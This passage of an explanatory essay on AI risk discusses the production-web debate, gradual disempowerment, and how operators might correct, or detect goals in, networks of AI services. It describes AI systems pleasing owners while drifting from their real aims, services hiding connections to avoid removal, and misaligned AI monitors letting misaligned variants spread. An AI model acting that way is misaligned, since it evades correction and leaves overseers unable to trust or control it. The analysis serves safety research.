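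Christiano answered that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. This part of the dispute is partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks competition can reduce it, while Christiano would say that alignment research had failed to fix a system whose alignment was reduced in this way.

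They also disagree about how much firms lose by looking after people. Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, Christiano estimated, this person's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to savings, the loss is even smaller:

$$\frac{10{,}000^{0.95/0.99}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.69$$

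The person keeps 69% of their original share, while their wealth has grown almost 7,000-fold. On these figures, competition only slowly eliminates people who spend a little on themselves.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that companies and countries interested only in power could gain a decisive lead early on. A country whose automated industries grew faster would threaten its rivals, which would then copy those industries. Critch also thought that groups with simple, similar aims might cooperate better than groups with complicated human values. Christiano asked for an example of this cooperation, but the discussion produced none that satisfied him. American manufacturers that gave their methods to Chinese rivals would lose business, so competition should eliminate that habit too.

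Christiano's objection is strong against the story's ending, where even the owners die, but weaker against the claim that a network can be hard to correct. A company can serve its shareholders faithfully and still harm people who own none of its shares, and if it stops causing that harm, its rivals can replace it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and several co-authors extended this kind of argument to culture and government under the name *gradual disempowerment*. *Position*, a conference version of their paper, argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. States funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on their citizens' work, would have little incentive to represent those citizens. AI could also give such states great influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise against them.

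*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might disempower people through short-sighted decisions. Each institution treats human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and removes it where it can. People keep their votes and formal authority, but these have little effect on decisions any more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the idea to everyday use of language models. If people who work with AI express values that they would not express alone, and outcompete people who work without it, a growing share of important work could reflect those distorted values.

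*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that competition could take power away from most people but doubts that it would do so to everyone. Even if wages disappear, people will still own companies, land and machines, and AI systems can invest on their behalf. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, truthful advisers will warn them of a coming disaster, and they can make a deal to prevent it. The essay therefore finds the argument most convincing where AI systems are misaligned or where a small group ends up with all the power. It guesses that the remaining case, where alignment works and everyone still loses power, is ten times less likely than either.

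Kulveit replied that AI systems will probably serve institutions, whose nominal leaders often have less control than they seem to. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Property owners likewise depend on a state to enforce their rights, so property offers limited protection.

Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. So although the tax authority is a good example of formal authority without control, it doesn't illustrate well how control could slip away unnoticed.

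*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, public distrust and open conflict. This also applies to the production web, where opposition appears in only one version and too late to matter. In the survival example, such feedback would mean that owners noticed how many of their attempts were failing and changed the rules well before round 20. This is likely if the failures are visible, but much less likely if each owner sees only one or two.

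### What to correct

If a composite pursues a goal, an operator may be able to change that goal in one place, such as a line in the composite's notes or the reward at the end of a chain. A process without a goal has no such place, and changing its parts may help only for a while.

Suppose the owners in the survival example reduce the hard-to-remove variant to 1% of the network. If they fill gaps with copies as before and the withdrawal rates stay at 10% and 2%, that variant will make up half the network again after 54 rounds. A change to the rules lasts longer. The owners could require a tested substitute for every service, so that when a service is withdrawn, the services that depend on it can switch to the substitute. Attempts to withdraw either variant would then succeed equally often, and the mix would stop shifting.

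It also matters who can withdraw a service. If only its owner can, a profitable service that harms other people will stay in use. A regulator with the power to withdraw it would change which services survive. In the production web, each board can slow down its own company but not its rivals, so the boards need an agreement that binds all of them, or a government that can impose one. Critch recommends both giving individual systems strong preferences against displacing humans and reducing the competitive pressure on them. Critch agreed with a commenter that fixing either problem would make the story implausible.

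The people or systems that enforce the rules must also stay outside the process. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Caring about humans uses resources, so misaligned variants spread unless the expected penalty for misalignment is large enough. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned variants as misalignment spreads among them.

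Suppose a misaligned variant saves 3 units of resources, the penalty is 10 units, and monitors catch half of all offenders when every monitor is aligned. The expected penalty starts at 5 units, so misaligned variants die out. Once 40% of the population is misaligned, only 60% of monitors are aligned, and the expected penalty falls to 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3 units. Above that point misaligned variants take over, even though the rules are the same. Monitors from outside the population would keep the expected penalty at 5 units.

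*Position* states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment on a global scale. A company that runs its own network of services is much better placed to find a remedy, because it can set the rules for all of them.

### How to tell a process from an agent

Replacing one participant doesn't show whether a network is an agent. The production web continues after such a replacement, but so would a composite agent whose goal lay in the connections between its parts.

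Timing is more informative, because selection works through differences in which services survive and so can respond to a withdrawal only after it has happened. Suppose the owners stop all withdrawals for six months and announce that they will then remove every service on which more than five others depend. If only selection is at work, nothing should change before the deadline. If services start hiding their connections or moving them elsewhere, something in the network is anticipating the removals.

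The announcement should describe an unfamiliar kind of removal, because earlier selection may have favoured services that react to familiar warnings. A reaction could also come from one part that plans ahead, or from several that each protect their own place in the system. If services accepted lower scores to keep other services running, that would be better evidence of a system-level goal.

The owners can also test whether the arithmetic explains the network's behavior. If they make the two withdrawal rates equal after round 20, the second variant's share should stay near 85%. If the share keeps rising, something other than the difference in withdrawal rates must be causing it, and a goal is one possible explanation.

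Companies in a production web would be harder to test, because each plans ahead for its own reasons and would oppose an unwelcome law as soon as a government announced it. The government could instead test them by offering to buy and close one company's factories for more than the factories could ever earn. If the companies are only competing, that company should sell and its rivals should take over its customers. If the other companies paid it to refuse, and paid more than its departure would cost them, their separate interests would not explain the payment.
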